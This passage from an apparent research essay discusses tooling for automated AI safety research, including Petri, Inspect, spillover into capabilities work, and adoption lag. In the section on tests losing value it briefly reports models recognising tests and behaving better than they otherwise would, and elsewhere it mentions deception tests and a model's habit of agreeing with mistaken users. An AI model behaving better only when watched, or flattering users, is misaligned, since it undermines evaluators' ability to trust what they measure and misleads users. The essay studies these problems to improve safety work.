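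This first result only shows whether the problem exists. To fix it, someone has to be able to retrain the model and check whether the training worked. Petri can help with the checking. Chen and colleagues used it to score their agent's attempts to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the best attempt needed only about 2,400 training examples.

### Whether the tools will last

New AI models can make old preparation useless. Hobbhahn expects almost all of it to become useless once AI systems match the best human safety researchers. For example, a guide to a difficult software package helps little if the next model can figure out the package without it. Shinkle and colleagues wrote their example guides with Claude 3.7. A year later, Kirgis and colleagues' agents did all their own engineering, so such guides may already matter less.

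Hobbhahn replies that preparation only has to stay useful long enough for each generation of AI to help make the next one safer. Prove2Me, the platform behind the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, is a good example from outside safety research. A later model may not need it, but it was still worth having in August 2026.

Data and tests should last longer than software written for one model. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend high-quality datasets for this reason in the appendices to their proposal, published by Forethought. Tan and colleagues tested agents from 2026 using Google's Gemma 2 model and a set of features that researchers had published for it in 2024. Those resources were still useful two years later, although results about an old model may not apply to newer ones.

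Tests also become less useful over time. As models improve, they may get nearly everything right, and Chen and colleagues note that researchers then have to choose new questions. Models can also recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would. For Petri's second version, Anthropic therefore reviewed the old situations, added realistic details to many of them and added a program that rejects implausible messages from the auditor. These changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. But Anthropic had hidden the opportunity to misbehave so well that some models didn't notice it.

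A test library needs ongoing maintenance, so a funder who pays to build one should also pay for its upkeep. The third version of Petri includes an add-on that can test a model with the same instructions and software that its real users get. If this works well, researchers may be able to update those instructions and software without rewriting every test situation.

### What capabilities researchers could gain

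Capabilities researchers can use many of the same tools, just as AI companies used Mathlib. The table ranks preparations for safety research from least to most likely to spill over into capabilities research. The ranking is a rough judgement, since nobody appears to have measured this spillover.

| Preparation | Likely spillover | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power set aside for safety research | Very low | Nobody else can use the same chips at the same time |
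| Guides to safety software | Low | Agents already use popular capabilities software fairly well |
| Tests and data about harmful behaviour | Low to moderate | They can also help companies build products that people trust |
| Written safety proposals | Moderate | Some ideas also make models more useful |
| Interpretability libraries | Moderate | Understanding a model can help people improve it |
| General testing software, such as Inspect | High | It can test coding and reasoning as well as safety |
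| Methods for managing teams of agents | High | They work for almost any research |
| Software that lets agents improve a score by themselves | Very high | The score can measure capabilities instead |

Inspect's collection of tests already covers coding, reasoning and general knowledge. *AstaBench* (2025), which tests how well agents do scientific research in general, cites both Inspect and the collection. AI companies were among Inspect's early contributors, so some were presumably using it.

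The software that Chen and colleagues published for their agents poses a clearer risk. If someone replaced the deception tests with mathematics tests, much of the software could help make a model more capable.

High spillover does less harm when capabilities researchers already have something similar. *InnovatorBench* (2025) tests agents on 20 tasks in language-model research, such as choosing training data and designing rewards, and includes software for running them. The leading companies have probably built much better systems, so publishing another one would help them little, but it could help a university safety group a lot. It could also help smaller developers, who may pay less attention to safety.

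Shinkle and colleagues think their proposals carry little risk, because they mainly correct a disadvantage of rarely used safety software. That argument is convincing for a guide to TransformerLens but weaker for a method of writing guides, which would work for any package.

Some people respond to this risk by keeping their plans private. In a comment on Hobbhahn's post, one researcher said concerns about misuse had kept them from publishing a proposal for a start-up that would automate alignment research. But when plans are kept secret, other safety groups may spend months building the same thing. A reasonable compromise would be to publish tests and guides freely, but restrict powerful research software to selected safety groups when the leading companies don't seem to have an equivalent.

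### Whether to wait for better models

Waiting until a better model can build the tools may take less work, but it can also delay them. Suppose the preparation takes 24 months at today's speed, and a model that arrives in 12 months will double that speed. A team that starts now will have 12 months of work left at today's speed when the model arrives, and will finish it in six, at month 18. A team that waits will need 12 months after the model arrives, and will finish at month 24.

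Starting now gets the tools ready six months sooner, but the team has to work for 18 months instead of 12. More generally:

Months gained by starting now = (1 − f) × w / m

Here w is how many months the team would otherwise wait, m is how many times faster the new model makes the work, and f is the share of the early work that becomes useless. The formula applies when the early work doesn't finish the job before the new model arrives. If half of the early work becomes useless, the gain in the example drops from six months to three. If the new model also makes the work ten times as fast, the gain is only about 18 days.

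Waiting is therefore a good choice for large programming jobs that a later model will probably do quickly. Shinkle and colleagues suggest that a researcher might spend six months finishing ten small projects and then two months on a big project with better AI, instead of starting with the big one and spending seven months on it. They recommend writing a detailed plan for the big project in the meantime.

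Other preparations will probably not get much faster. Hobbhahn mentions improving physical security, changing a company's habits and persuading its leaders to provide computing power. These can take months or years however good the AI is. In the formula, m stays close to 1 for such work, so starting a month later means finishing nearly a month later, and a safety group should start with these preparations.

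The little evidence on total preparation time suggests it is long. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post, who was trying to start an organisation for automated safety research, estimated that the infrastructure could take over two years to build. AISI says it spent two years building the system described in its playbook. Other groups can now copy parts of that system, so they should need less time.

### Evidence that preparation shortens the lag

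An experiment would provide the most convincing evidence. Before a new model came out, a funder could give prepared tests and software to half of a group of similar safety teams, then record how many days each team took to get a reliable result with the model. All the teams would need access to the model on the same day. Researchers could also follow teams that adopt Inspect at different times, much as economists compared pairs of universities before and after they joined BITNET.

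*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) provides a measure that such a study could use. It examines papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and compares each tested model with the best public model available at the time of the test. The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap was growing by about four points a year.

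Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the test date for most papers. Among the 746 papers that stated it, the median gap was only 3.52 points, perhaps because the estimated dates are wrong or because careful authors test newer models. A gap in points can also grow when models improve faster, even if researchers test them just as quickly, so a study of adoption would have to convert it into months.

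Nobody seems to have used this method to compare safety researchers who have prepared tools with those without them. Apollo's statement about Inspect is the closest thing to a measurement of time saved, but it comes from one organisation, and AISI chose to publish it. It also concerns the time needed to build certain features, not the time from a model's release to a result.

Chen and colleagues tested whether parts of their prepared system helped agents to correct a model's habit of agreeing with mistaken users. Their agents normally started with a literature survey written by other agents. With the survey, the best method closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20.7% without it. Letting agents read one another's results raised the figure from 17.1% to 23.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain part of these differences. The results suggest that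 preparation can improve what agents achieve in a fixed time, but they don't show how many days it takes off the adoption lag.

Shared tools can also be slow to support new models. Neuronpedia announced support for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in November 2025, eleven months after the model came out, and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b about three months after its release. The site may have added them earlier, since its staff joked that they had waited too long to write the announcement. But a safety group that relied on such a tool could lose most of a short head start waiting for an update.

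Inspect's records could provide better evidence with fairly little effort. Groups that use Inspect could look up when they first tested each new model, compare that with the model's release date, and see whether the delay shortened after they switched to Inspect.
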